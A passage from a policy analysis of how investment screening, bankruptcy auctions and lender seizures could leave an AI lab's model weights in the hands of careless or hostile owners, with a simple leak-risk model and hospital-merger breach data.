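| Share of notices cleared with an agreement | 21% | 9.6% | 7% |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year end | 246 | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 43 | 79 | 40 |

The large fall came in 2024, the year before President Trump issued his investment policy. The further drop from 9.6 to 7 percent is partly due to a difference in counting. The National Law Review gives the 2024 figure as a share of distinct notices, but the 2025 figure is a share of all 207 notices, including 37 that parties withdrew and refiled within the year. Without those 37, the 2025 share is about 9 percent.

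Site visits fell by half in 2025, but 2024 was unusually busy, and the 2025 figure is close to that of 2023. The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 must also have prevented some visits. There is strong evidence that CFIUS makes fewer agreements than it did in 2023, but weaker evidence that its supervision is in long-term decline.

Even so, with only 40 visits a year to check 234 agreements, each agreement would get a visit about every six years if officials spread them evenly. Officials presumably visit the riskiest companies more often, and auditors and company reports provide some oversight between visits. But an attacker who found a weakness at Halden the month after a visit might still have years to use it.

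Penalties have become rarer too. CFIUS issued a record four fines in 2023 and reported none in 2025, although A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that officials found breaches on a number of visits that year. The committee often works with a company to fix a breach instead of fining it. This may protect the technology sooner, but a buyer has less reason to spend on security if it doesn't expect to be fined for breaches.

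The policy itself is a bigger reason to expect change. It directs CFIUS to stop using complex, open-ended agreements and to prefer "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted by A&O Shearman. This makes sense for risks that a company can remove with a single step, such as selling a building near a naval base or replacing a suspect supplier's equipment. But weights need protection for as long as the file exists. An agreement that ended once Laurentide had built a secure data centre would not control who maintained it afterwards.

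Fenwick concludes that the policy hasn't yet meaningfully changed what CFIUS does, because more than half of notices still go to a full investigation. The committee also ended slightly fewer agreements and conditions in 2025 than in 2024, 23 compared with 25.

### What investors from four allied countries are spared

A company from Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom doesn't escape the duty to file automatically. To be an excepted investor, it must meet several conditions, and so must its parent companies:

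- it is organised, and has its main place of business, in one of the four countries or the United States;
- at least three-quarters of its directors are nationals of those countries;
- any foreign investor with 10 percent or more of its votes also comes from one of the four;
- investors from those countries or the United States hold a majority of its shares if it trades on a stock exchange there, or at least 80 percent if it doesn't;
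- it has not recently broken certain laws, such as those on sanctions and exports, or misled CFIUS.

Excepted investors have no duty to file, and CFIUS can't review their investments that bring a board seat or access to technical information but no control. If a Canadian company bought 8 percent of Halden and received confidential details of its training methods, CFIUS couldn't review the deal, even if the company kept those details on an unprotected laptop. CFIUS could still review a takeover by the same company.

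None of the conditions covers security competence, and neither does the test for countries. The committee keeps a country on the list if its government runs an effective system for screening foreign investment and coordinates with the United States. That is a sensible way to stop a Chinese state company from buying a US lab through a Canadian subsidiary, but it doesn't measure how securely a Canadian software company stores its files.

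### The Known Investor pilot

The Treasury has a pilot programme that collects information from investors in advance. It wants to turn the pilot into the Known Investor Program, a faster route for frequent buyers from allied and partner countries. Officials keep the names of the pilot's participants confidential. Chris Pilkerton, who leads CFIUS, expects the full programme to start early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

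The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists 15 draft tests for entry to the program. Some would require an investor to have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years, to expect to file another within twelve months, and to have received no notice in the past five years that it misled the committee or broke a mitigation agreement.

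Nearly all the others concern the investor's ties to adversary countries. The investor can't have its headquarters in one. No adversary government may own more than 10 percent of it or appoint a director, and none of its directors or officers may be a national of an adversary country or work mainly from one. It also fails if more than half its employees, or all its laboratories, are in such countries.

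Two of the tests come closer to examining security. They exclude investors who use equipment or components from companies on certain US blacklists, or who build such parts into products for others. This could keep out some hardware that a hostile state might have tampered with, but the tests still depend on where the equipment came from. An investor whose servers were all American would pass both, even if the servers hadn't received a software update since 2021.

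Investors who pass the tests then answer a long questionnaire, in which the Treasury asks about their policies, training and controls for cybersecurity, intellectual property, physical security and supply chains. It also asks whether an investor can reach the data, systems and proprietary information of the companies it owns, which is the right question to ask about Laurentide and Halden. The programme excludes investors that are too close to an adversary, but the draft sets no minimum standard for security, so an investor with poor security only has to describe it truthfully.

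It isn't known what officials would do with a bad answer. They could remember it when the investor next tried to buy something sensitive. According to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions*, each deal would still go through the normal legal process, so joining the Known Investor program doesn't guarantee approval.

Supporters have a good argument that the programme could improve scrutiny of security. In an ordinary review, officials have 45 days, or 90 if they open an investigation, to learn about the buyer, the target and the deal together. If they already had the buyer's answers, they would have more time to study its network. Pilkerton described the aim to The National as "super deep due diligence on folks that are frequent filers".

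He also said that officials could then concentrate on the terms of each deal, because they would already know who was buying. That works well for ownership, which tends to change slowly and leaves a paper trail, but a company's security can deteriorate sharply between deals. The Treasury has asked the public how often investors should update their answers, and for cybersecurity they would have to do so often.

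### Allied buyers of American technology

Most foreign buyers come from friendly countries. In 2025 CFIUS reviewed 166 filings that involved US companies with critical technologies. Japan accounted for 20 of them, the most of any country, followed by France with 16, Israel with 15 and Germany with 13. China had eight, the same number as Canada. If weak security is common among buyers, most of those with weak security will come from countries that officials have little reason to distrust.

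The public learns little about how CFIUS treats these buyers. CFIUS must keep what companies tell it confidential, normally including the fact that they filed. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to buy Ampere Computing, a Californian designer of data-centre processors, for $6.5 billion. If CFIUS asked how SoftBank would protect Ampere's designs, the public would find out only if the companies revealed it.

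An older case shows that coming from an allied country doesn't guarantee a buyer approval. In 2016 the German chipmaker Infineon agreed to buy Wolfspeed, a maker of power and radio chips, from its American parent company, Cree. The two companies abandoned the sale in February 2017 because they couldn't resolve CFIUS's national security concerns. Wolfspeed's technology had military uses, and officials may have wanted it to stay under American ownership, so the case isn't evidence that they doubted Infineon's ability to keep secrets.

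CFIUS reports that countries with closer ties to the United States have also used cyber espionage and other intelligence collection to obtain American technology. That is mainly a reason to ask about an allied owner's loyalty and what its government could make it do. It doesn't show that companies in those countries protect technology badly, and a country's record can't settle that question for any one company. A Canadian bank, for example, might guard Halden's weights far better than Laurentide would.

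### Laurentide's choice

Suppose Laurentide belongs to its Canadian founders, has an entirely Canadian board and has never filed with CFIUS. It would qualify as an excepted investor but not as a known investor, since it hasn't made three filings in three years. It would have no duty to tell CFIUS that it was buying Halden. Unless export rules required a licence, it could close the purchase and have a copy of the weights in Montreal three days later.

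CFIUS would probably learn of the sale from newspaper reports. The committee could then open a review, impose temporary measures and eventually require Laurentide to return the weights to Halden's servers. By then, an attacker might have copied them from the Montreal network, possibly without either company knowing.

Laurentide could also file voluntarily before closing. Its lenders might insist on this, since a cleared deal is normally safe from a later order to sell. Officials would then see its cybersecurity plan, or learn that it had none, and could make SL3 protection a condition of clearance. Whether they did would depend on which questions they asked and how seriously they took a threat that the buyer didn't intend.

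## What happens to model weights in a bankruptcy or fire sale

Halden's owners might have to sell because the lab has run out of money. In a distressed sale, the owners need to sell quickly and for as much as they can get, and the lab may soon be unable to pay the people who guard its weights. Bankrupt American companies often sell under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a buyer take assets free of most earlier debts and claims if a judge approves. The law firm Covington recommends these sales to foreign companies as a fast, predictable and often cheap way to enter the American market.

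Nobody knows exactly how a court would treat an AI lab's weights. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says there have been virtually no bankruptcies over AI assets to guide judges. The usual example, Builder.ai, went into bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, but that case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims for the company's technology, so it offers little guidance on protecting a powerful model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, cites an article that questioned whether programmers had done by hand the work that Builder.ai credited to AI. The paper deliberately leaves out companies that, like Halden, both develop and provide their own model.

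### Halden's sale, step by step

Suppose Halden owes a lender $60 million, secured on everything it owns, and files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11. Its managers normally stay in charge under the court's supervision, but they have to run the company for the benefit of its creditors. The filing also stops the lender from seizing the weights without the court's permission.

Almost every legal interest Halden had on the day it filed becomes part of the bankruptcy estate. Bankruptcy doesn't give Halden new rights, so if it built its model on one licensed from another company, it can sell only what the licence allows. *The New Distressed Asset*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that courts haven't decided whether a model becomes legally unusable when the licences for its training data end. These legal doubts may lower the price of the weights, but they wouldn't deter a thief.

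Next, Halden needs cash to operate until the sale. New lenders often want a claim on substantially all of a bankrupt company's assets, and they usually insist on a budget. Whether Halden can keep its security team may then depend on a lender that is trying to limit spending.

Halden's advisers invite bidders into a data room, an online collection of confidential documents. Bidders will also want proof that the model works. Halden could let them question it through the normal interface without handing over the weights, but a bidder might ask for a copy to test on its own machines. The managers would then have to decide whether to refuse and risk losing the bid.

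One bidder, called the stalking horse, may agree to set a minimum price before the auction in return for compensation if someone outbids it. The secured lender can make a credit bid, offering the debt it is owed instead of cash. Halden's lender could therefore bid up to $60 million without paying cash, and might own the weights afterward because nobody offered more.

Finally, the judge decides whether to approve the sale. If the judge finds that the buyer acted in good faith, an appeal normally can't undo the sale unless a court put the sale on hold first. Anyone who doubts the buyer's security therefore has to object before the sale closes.

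| Stage | Who can see or copy the weights | Who pays for security | Who must seek the best return for creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Halden's authorised staff | The estate | Halden's managers |
| New loan | The same staff; the lender has a claim on the file but no copy | The estate, within the lender's budget | Halden's managers |
| Data room | Bidders can test the model, and can copy it if the managers allow | The estate | Halden's managers, watched by a committee of creditors |
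| Bids and auction | The remaining bidders, on the same terms | The estate | Halden's managers |
| Court approval | Halden's authorised staff | The estate | Halden's managers, whose choice the judge reviews |
| Handover | The buyer, and anyone else who still has a copy | The buyer | Nobody, as far as the weights are concerned |

If Halden were closing down under Chapter 7, a trustee would replace the managers and take over their duty to creditors. Either way, no one in the table has a duty to choose the bidder who would best protect the weights.

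The sale also wouldn't recover every authorised copy of the weights. The British bank that licensed Halden's model could probably go on using it, because section 365(n) of the Code generally lets a licensee of intellectual property keep its rights when a bankrupt owner rejects the licence. The Code counts trade secrets as intellectual property, and closed weights may well qualify. Halden's buyer would then depend on the bank's security as well as its own to protect the weights.

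### Creditors and the cost of guarding a file

Bankruptcy law is meant to get the most value out of a failed company, while national security law restricts deals that the parties would otherwise make. In *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk*, Wu (2026) argues that Congress built the two as separate systems with conflicting goals. He writes about defence contractors, but Halden's managers would face the same conflict whenever they paid the security team with money that creditors want back.

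The creditors do have a reason to protect the weights, but only until the buyer has paid: bidders will pay much less for a model that is circulating among criminals. The reason is strongest when creditors expect a high price. Protecting the weights through a five-month sale costs $10 million, at the earlier figure of $2 million a month. That is worth paying for a model that will sell for $70 million, but if the best bid is likely to be $8 million, creditors would do better to cut the security team or stop the sale.

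The managers may also want to sell material that nobody thought of as a product. Spencer Fane describes a market in which other developers buy a failed AI company's internal messages, engineering records, emails and human feedback as training data. The firm worries that a hurried seller might hand over privileged legal advice or other companies' trade secrets without checking. A hurried sale might also reveal Halden's own training methods, perhaps to a different buyer from the one who gets the weights.

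Wu thinks the law intervenes too late. Private equity firms bought more than 1,500 defence contractors between 2000 and 2022, typically with money borrowed against the contractors' own assets. He argues that these debts often lead to bankruptcy years later, and one of his proposals is to review such purchases when they happen. A similar review for AI labs would cover American buyers and examine their debts. If Ridgeway bought Halden with money borrowed against Halden's assets, the weights would be collateral from the first day, and one year of poor retail sales could lead to their being auctioned.

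### A 60-day auction and a 90-day review

Bankruptcy sales can move quickly. Pine Gate Renewables, a solar company, filed for bankruptcy in November 2025 and chose an Israeli-owned buyer for a large group of its projects less than two months later. The sale closed in February 2026, after regulatory approvals. Covington notes that some antitrust waiting periods are shorter in bankruptcy, but CFIUS reviews are not automatically faster.

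The hypothetical timetable below compares a fast auction with CFIUS's 45-day review and 45-day investigation. It assumes that Halden picks a winner after 50 days and that a foreign winner needs ten more days to submit a notice that CFIUS accepts.

| Day | Auction | CFIUS, if the winner is foreign and files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halden files for bankruptcy | |
| 20 | The judge approves the bidding rules and the data room opens | |
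| 50 | The auction ends | The parties prepare a notice |
| 60 | An American buyer can close | CFIUS accepts the notice and starts its review |
| 105 | | The review ends |
| 150 | | Any investigation ends |

A foreign buyer might therefore close three months later than an American one, and Halden's estate would have to spend $6 million guarding the weights in the meantime. Suppose a foreign company bids $70 million and Cask Street bids $65 million. Subtracting the $6 million leaves the foreign bid worth $64 million to creditors, before they allow for staff salaries or the chance that CFIUS objects. They would prefer Cask Street, which has no security team, even if the foreign company had an excellent one.

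Bidders can shorten the delay. A foreign stalking horse can sign its agreement and approach CFIUS before the bankruptcy begins, and the parties can file a 30-day declaration instead of a full notice. If Laurentide qualified as an excepted investor, it could avoid the delay by closing without telling CFIUS. Creditors might well encourage this, since they would already have their money if CFIUS later ordered Laurentide to sell.

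### What the 2018 law covers

CFIUS can review bankruptcy sales, and a judge's approval does not replace the committee's. The 2018 reform expressly covered deals arising from a bankruptcy or another default on debt, as a note to the regulations, reprinted by FindLaw, confirms. The reform mostly wrote existing practice into law, since CFIUS had already approved a Chinese company's purchase from a bankrupt American battery maker in January 2013.

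But the note applies only to deals that CFIUS could already review, so the acquirer still has to be foreign. Bankruptcy also doesn't widen the President's power. Under the Treasury Department's *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800 Unofficial*, he can block a deal only on credible evidence that "the foreign person" involved might threaten national security.

CFIUS can also review deals designed to evade it. In one of the rule's examples, a foreign company secretly gives an American citizen the money to buy a US business on its behalf. CFIUS could therefore review Cask Street's bid if a foreign company were using the fund as a front, but not if the money and the decisions were really American.

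### Weights without a business

A foreign buyer of Halden's assets comes within CFIUS's reach only if those assets amount to a US business. The examples in the regulations, on CustomsMobile, suggest how officials would decide:

- A foreign company that buys only an American company's proprietary software has not acquired a US business.
- If it also buys the customer lists, branding, trademarks, domain names and internet presence, it has acquired one.
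- A manufacturer is still a US business if it stopped production a week before the sale but transfers its employees, know-how and customer relationships.
- A maker of armoured vehicles is still a US business after a year of inactivity and in bankruptcy, provided that its factories work, some key former employees would return, and its technology and customer lists are current.

Halden would therefore not avoid review just by going bankrupt and switching off its service. A foreign buyer might avoid review if it took only the weights, since a file of weights looks much more like the software in the first example than like the vehicle maker. Cask Street's bundle of weights, code and cloud contracts is somewhere between the two, so if Cask Street were foreign, CFIUS would have a better case for reviewing the bundle than the file alone.

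Oddly, a foreign company that took on Halden's engineers and security team would clearly face a review, while one that bought only the file, and had nobody who knew how to protect it, might not. CFIUS may still be able to review the second sale. The examples assume no other relevant facts, the committee makes the first decision about its own jurisdiction, and the rule against evasion would apply if the parties had left out the staff and brand to avoid a review. A buyer that never wanted the staff or brand would be harder to catch. Officials would then have to rely on export controls, if any applied to the model, to keep the file in the country.

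### A foreign lender's claim on the weights

A foreign bank can lend to Halden and take the weights as collateral without review, because a loan does not by itself give the bank control. Under the lending rule, which FindLaw reprints, CFIUS accepts a filing about a loan only when an actual or threatened default makes it significantly likely that the lender will gain control or certain other rights.

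In the rule's example, an American company defaults on a loan from a foreign bank and files for bankruptcy. The bank is the only creditor with a claim secured by the company's main assets, and the company owes the bank more than those assets are worth. The bank will probably receive them, and they make up a US business, so CFIUS would accept a notice before the court transferred them. The same thing could happen to Halden if its $60 million lender were foreign and nobody else made a serious bid.

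The rule doesn't cover foreign members of a banking syndicate if they need the consent of a majority of the American members to act against the borrower, or if they don't lead the syndicate and the contract prevents them from gaining control. When a foreign bank lends in the ordinary course of business, the committee also considers whether the bank has arranged for US nationals to manage the company. This reduces the risk of foreign influence but doesn't guarantee that the new managers know how to protect weights.

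A lender with a claim only on the weights may get a file that doesn't count as a US business, in which case CFIUS might not be able to review the transfer. CFIUS also won't consider an ordinary loan until the borrower is in financial trouble, so its review begins when Halden has the least money to protect the weights during the review.

### Camille Stewart on exposure in court

A bankruptcy can expose technology even if an American buyer wins the auction or no one does. *Full Court Press* (Stewart, 2020) identifies three ways this could happen. Stewart, a lawyer and former Homeland Security adviser, was worried about China and other adversaries.

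A bankrupt company has to give the court a list of its assets, debts, income, contracts and leases. Almost anyone can ask for the court's records unless a judge restricts access to them.

Creditors can question the company about its property and finances at meetings that the law bars the judge from attending. In Chapter 11, a committee of creditors can also investigate how the business works.

**Inspection by bidders.** Possible buyers may examine patents, technical drawings and trade secrets before they decide whether to bid.

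Filings are unlikely to reveal the weights, since Halden could list the model as an asset without attaching the file. A hacker might still use a list of contracts to find out which cloud companies store copies, or a list of debts to find out whether the lab had stopped paying its security suppliers. Inspection is more dangerous, because a bidder could learn Halden's training methods from a few days of documents and interviews and then lose the auction on purpose.

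Bankruptcy judges can already keep filings confidential, restrict what parties disclose and examine evidence in private, even if nobody asks them to. Stewart proposed adding a secrecy order for sensitive technology, modelled on the orders that restrict some patent applications but less severe. She also proposed training for judges, contacts for them in government, and software that would compare the technology in court filings with official lists of emerging technologies.

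Judges already ask for proof of CFIUS and export reviews when the link to national security is plain, and she thought they should also ask in less obvious cases. Few others in the courtroom have a reason to raise the matter. The company and its buyer want to close the deal, creditors want their money quickly, and a losing American bidder would probably lack the legal standing to demand a review.

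Parts of her article are out of date. She suggested that judges could spot deals within CFIUS's jurisdiction from the industry codes in bankruptcy filings, but the Treasury replaced its industry-based filing rule in 2020. She also complained that the government had no formal process for finding unfiled deals, but CFIUS investigated 90 such deals in 2025.

Stewart wrote about foreign adversaries, but her main point about exposure applies to bidders of any nationality. An American bidder with careless staff could also leak Halden's documents, and a secrecy order would bind that bidder as firmly as it would a Chinese bidder. But the order would only forbid disclosure, and would not make Cask Street's servers harder to break into.

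### From Global Crossing to iRobot

The cases that people usually cite all concern foreign buyers or bidders. The first four come from Stewart's article.

| Bankrupt company | Date | Foreign bidder or buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing, telecoms | 2003 | Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, with Singapore Technologies Telemedia | Hutchison withdrew |
| A123 Systems, batteries | 2012–13 | Wanxiang of China | Wanxiang won the auction and CFIUS approved |
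| ATopTech, chip design | 2017 | Avatar Integrated Systems, whose main shareholder was a Hong Kong company | Avatar bought the assets; CFIUS eventually approved |
| Takata's American business, car parts | 2017–18 | Key Safety Systems, a Michigan company with a Chinese owner | The court, the parties and CFIUS agreed on a plan |
| iRobot, robot vacuum cleaners | 2025–26 | Picea of Shenzhen | Picea acquired the whole company |

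Global Crossing planned to leave bankruptcy by selling itself to two Asian companies, one of them from Hong Kong. The court remarked that the Hong Kong firm's connection to the Chinese government made CFIUS approval "difficult or impossible". The prospect of a review was enough to make the firm drop out, fifteen years before the 2018 CFIUS reform.

Wanxiang first offered $465 million for 80 percent of A123, which had received substantial government funding. It gave up after members of Congress objected and it became clear that the deal would need a CFIUS filing. A123 went bankrupt in October 2012, and in December Wanxiang beat an American bidder, Johnson Controls, at the auction. CFIUS approved the purchase the following month. Experts who spoke anonymously to Stewart suspected that Wanxiang expected an easier path through bankruptcy. They may have been right, but CFIUS never ruled on the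 first offer, so we can't conclude from this case that it treated the second more leniently.

In the ATopTech sale, Synopsys, a rival chip-software company and a creditor, asked Avatar for information and raised concerns about CFIUS. Avatar obtained a court order that blocked the requests, and the judge approved the sale in May 2017. Stewart writes in her main text that the deal "went through without a CFIUS review", but a footnote adds that CFIUS eventually reviewed and approved it. These statements can both be true if the review came after the purchase, in which case Avatar already had the technology while officials were deciding whether it should. Courts also can't rely on rivals to report security risks. Synopsys had a commercial reason to obstruct the sale, which would make any judge cautious about its warnings.

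A foreign company can begin a takeover by buying the target's debt, as Picea did with iRobot. In November 2025 a subsidiary of Picea, iRobot's main manufacturer, bought $191 million of iRobot's debt. iRobot filed for bankruptcy the next month with the takeover already agreed. Picea acquired iRobot's shares through a reorganisation plan, not a section 363 sale.

Two members of Congress asked the Treasury on 8 January 2026 to review the deal, fearing that someone could use the technology to spy on Americans. On 20 January the government told the court that a CFIUS review could affect the deal's timing, terms and completion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026). Officials can evidently do what Stewart wanted judges to do, at least when the company is well known.

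The judge approved the plan two days later, although other regulators still had to clear the sale, according to Inside Retail's *Judge clears bankrupt IRobot’s sale to Chinese manufacturer*. On 23 January iRobot (2026) announced that Picea had acquired all its shares. It had also set up an American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to handle data protection. The process took just over a month, according to A3's *Acquisition Completed, iRobot Outlines Plans for US/EU Consumer Data Protections*. It isn't clear whether CFIUS cleared the deal before it closed.

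### 23andMe and the privacy ombudsman

The sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, is a better guide to what a court might do with American bidders. The company went bankrupt in March 2025, holding the genetic data of millions of customers. The final bidders were Regeneron, a drug company, which offered $256 million, and TTAM, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which offered $305 million. Both were American, so CFIUS had no authority to review either bid.

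When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that its privacy policy doesn't allow, the judge can appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who reports on the risks to customers. The judge must consider the report, but the ombudsman can't veto the sale. In 23andMe's case, an ombudsman filed a report, and many states went to court to demand that the sale require customers' consent. The buyer, TTAM, promised to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board. The judge approved the sale in June 2025.

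Most of those promises limit what the buyer may do with the data, so they are not a close model for guarding weights. But the case shows that a court can scrutinize domestic bidders during a fast auction and still sell to the highest one. The court could scrutinize them because customers had privacy rights and the Code provided someone to represent them.

If Halden's training data included customers' conversations, the judge might appoint a privacy ombudsman, who would ask whether the buyer could lawfully use them. The ombudsman would not assess whether a criminal could steal the weights from Cask Street and use them to attack a hospital, and the Bankruptcy Code has no equivalent official for dangerous technology.

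Congress could create a similar post for model security. An independent expert would inspect each serious bidder's systems between the opening of the data room and the auction, and the judge would have to read the expert's report before approving a sale. This would cover American and foreign buyers alike and add little time to the sale. The report might not be enough, though, because a judge who learned that the highest bidder had the weakest security would still need a legal reason to choose another bidder.

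If state law required AI labs to protect their weights, a judge might refuse to let a bankrupt lab neglect them. In 1986, in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated property in breach of state laws that protect public health and safety, and the same logic could apply to weights. State laws on AI developers currently set no minimum level of security for a judge to enforce.

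### The planned British exemption

The British government plans to exempt some officials who take charge of insolvent companies from the NSI Act's duty to notify. These officials can gain control of a company when they are appointed, so without an exemption they may have to wait for approval before starting work, and a failing lab's security could collapse in the meantime.

The exemption would cover the official's appointment but not the later sale. Anyone who then bought a British Halden's shares would have to notify the government as a new acquirer. Cask Street would have no duty to notify either way, because it would be buying only assets, but the minister could still call in its purchase.

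The plan leaves one gap, because the official may control the weights for weeks or months and is more likely to be an accountant than a security engineer. The government could exempt officials from the duty to notify only if they leave the weights where they are and keep the security staff until the sale.

### Sales that no judge sees

A lab in financial trouble may never reach a court. If Halden defaults, American commercial law generally lets a secured lender seize the collateral and sell it without a judge's permission, if it does so peacefully and on commercially reasonable terms. That standard protects the borrower and other creditors from an unfairly low price, but it doesn't require the lender to ask how a buyer would store the weights.

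Antitrust officials may not be notified of the seizure either. CustomsMobile's *Certain acquisitions by creditors and insurers* shows that a creditor that acquires collateral, forecloses or takes assets in a genuine debt work-out does not have to file a merger notice if it made the loan in the ordinary course of business. The CFIUS rule on defaults would still cover a foreign lender that gained a US business, but no federal review would remain for a seizure by an American lender.

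Halden could also raise money by licensing copies of its model. In another example in the CFIUS regulations, a foreign company licenses important military technology from an American manufacturer, and the license is not a covered control transaction. A desperate lab might license its weights to several American and foreign companies in a month, and each would have a full copy to protect. Halden's owners would not have sold anything that counted as a business, and export controls would apply only to the copies that went to foreign customers.

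## Whether a careless owner is as dangerous as a hostile one

If Halden were failing, Ridgeway and a company controlled by a hostile state might both bid for it. CFIUS could block the state-controlled company's bid but not Ridgeway's. How much this matters depends on how likely each owner is to hand over Halden's weights or let someone steal them, and a short formula makes the comparison easier.

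### One formula for handovers and thefts

Let *d* be the chance that an owner hands the weights to someone who shouldn't have them, and *t* the chance that they get out against its wishes if it doesn't. Both cover the same period, say the five years after a sale. A theft by a hacker counts towards *t*, as does a leak by an employee or a licensee. The chance *L* that the weights leak is then

*L* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *t*.

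The factor (1 − *d*) is there because a theft adds to the total only if the owner hasn't already given the weights away. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

| Buyer | *d* | *t* | *L* | Added risk compared with the careful buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.466 |
| Careless and domestic | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.307 | 0.248 |
| Careful and domestic | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0 |

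Dividing 0.466 by 0.248 gives about 1.9, so on these figures, about two sales to careless buyers add as much expected leakage as one sale to a hostile buyer.

Laurentide, the Canadian company, would score almost the same as Ridgeway if its network were equally weak. With a *d* of 0.02, to reflect that the Canadian government might compel it to share something, its chance of a leak would be 0.314, less than one percentage point above Ridgeway's.

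The result depends heavily on the careless owner's *t*. The next table changes only that number.

| Careless owner's *t* | Careless owner's *L* | Careless sales that add as much risk as one hostile sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.109 | 9.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.208 | 3.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.307 | 1.9 |
| 0.52 | 0.525 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.703 | 0.7 |

If *t* is 0.10, the government should probably spend most of its effort on hostile buyers. If it is 0.52, a careless owner is as likely to lose the weights as a hostile one. In the earlier example, where neglect doubled Halden's yearly risk every year, the chance of a theft within five years was 51 percent, very close to 0.52. Those figures were also invented, but they assumed only that the owner kept cutting corners.

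The comparison also depends on the hostile buyer's *d*. A company that takes orders from its government might have a *d* of 0.95, in which case about 3.6 careless sales would match one hostile sale.

The formula also wrongly treats all leaks as equally harmful. A hostile owner can pass on the next model as well as the current one. If a handover did twice as much harm as a theft, the original figure of 1.9 would rise to 3.9. But a thief might publish the weights for anyone to use, which a rival government would probably avoid. If a theft did twice as much harm as a handover, the figure would fall to 0.9.

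The total risk from each kind of buyer also depends on how many sales it makes up. Suppose ten labs change hands, with one going to a hostile buyer, four to careless ones and five to careful ones. The four careless sales add 0.99 expected leaks, about twice as many as the hostile sale. If CFIUS blocks the hostile sale, nearly all the remaining added risk comes from buyers that it may have no power to review. So even someone who believes a hostile buyer is much worse than a careless one can think that the next improvement in policy should deal with carelessness.

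### Where the labs stand on RAND's scale

No lab publishes a tested value of *t*, so the evidence has to come from judgements about labs' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It adds that some have adopted measures from higher levels. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved software to run on certain machines, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but it does this through network settings, while SL4 requires the limit to be built into hardware.

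A year earlier, Thiergart had estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. Together, the two assessments suggest slow progress. But both are informed opinions rather than audits, and they could differ because the two assessors applied different standards.

The labs have also made basic mistakes. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. In March, a misconfigured website system had revealed information about the model early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. None of these incidents gave outsiders the model weights. But a similar configuration mistake could expose a server that stores weights, and the contractor incident suggests that companies holding licensed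 copies could also be a weak point.

If the leading labs are at about SL3, then Halden is a realistic lab and Ridgeway, at SL1, would be much less secure. That supports a higher *t* for Ridgeway than for Halden's present owners, but RAND doesn't attach probabilities to its levels, so we can't use them to determine whether the right number is 0.10 or 0.50.

### The record of theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and noted that protection varies between developers. No confirmed theft seems to have become public since then. The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted differ from theft because the people who passed on the weights had received them legitimately. They still count toward *t*, since neither company wanted the weights to spread.

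The clean record is reassuring, but less than it appears. Suppose that ten labs have each held valuable closed weights for three years, which makes 30 lab-years without a theft. If every lab faces the same yearly chance *p*, the probability of such a record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰.

With *p* at 9 percent, that probability is still about 6 percent, so a statistician using the usual 5 percent threshold couldn't rule it out. Over five years, a 9 percent yearly risk adds up to about 38 percent, which is higher than the 30 percent assumed for the careless buyer. A yearly risk of almost zero would fit the record even better, but thirty lab-years are too few to choose between these values.

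The calculation also assumes that someone would notice a theft and announce it, but an intelligence service that stole a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret. The labs in the record have the largest security teams, so their experience is weak evidence about a retail chain or an investment fund that has just bought its first model.

### Data breaches around hospital mergers

Other industries have many more takeovers and reported break-ins. American hospitals are especially useful to study because they must report large breaches of patient data to the government. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) matched those reports from 2010 to 2022 with a commercial database of hospital mergers.

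Hospitals that merge may differ from hospitals that don't, so comparing the two directly could be misleading. Clement therefore compared merging hospitals with hospitals that also merged, but whose mergers closed at least two years later. The comparison ran from one year before each merger closed to one year after. This method, called stacked difference-in-differences, repeats the comparison for each merger and pools the results.

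| Type of breach | Hospitals that merged later | Hospitals around their merger | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 3.2% | 6.1% | 4.2 |
| Hacking | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.6 |
| Hacking before closing | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| Hacking after closing | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| Misconduct or mistakes by insiders | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 (not statistically significant) |

The last column adjusts for differences between hospitals and over time, so it doesn't equal the gap between the other two. The overall effect is large but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points.

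More than half of the increase in hacking came before the deals closed and the new owners took control. Clement suggests that hackers learn from news of a merger where to find money and distracted staff. A technology chief who expects to lose the job may stop fixing problems, and hackers can impersonate the outside auditors. After closing, the two companies have to connect computer systems that were never designed to work together, which creates new weaknesses.

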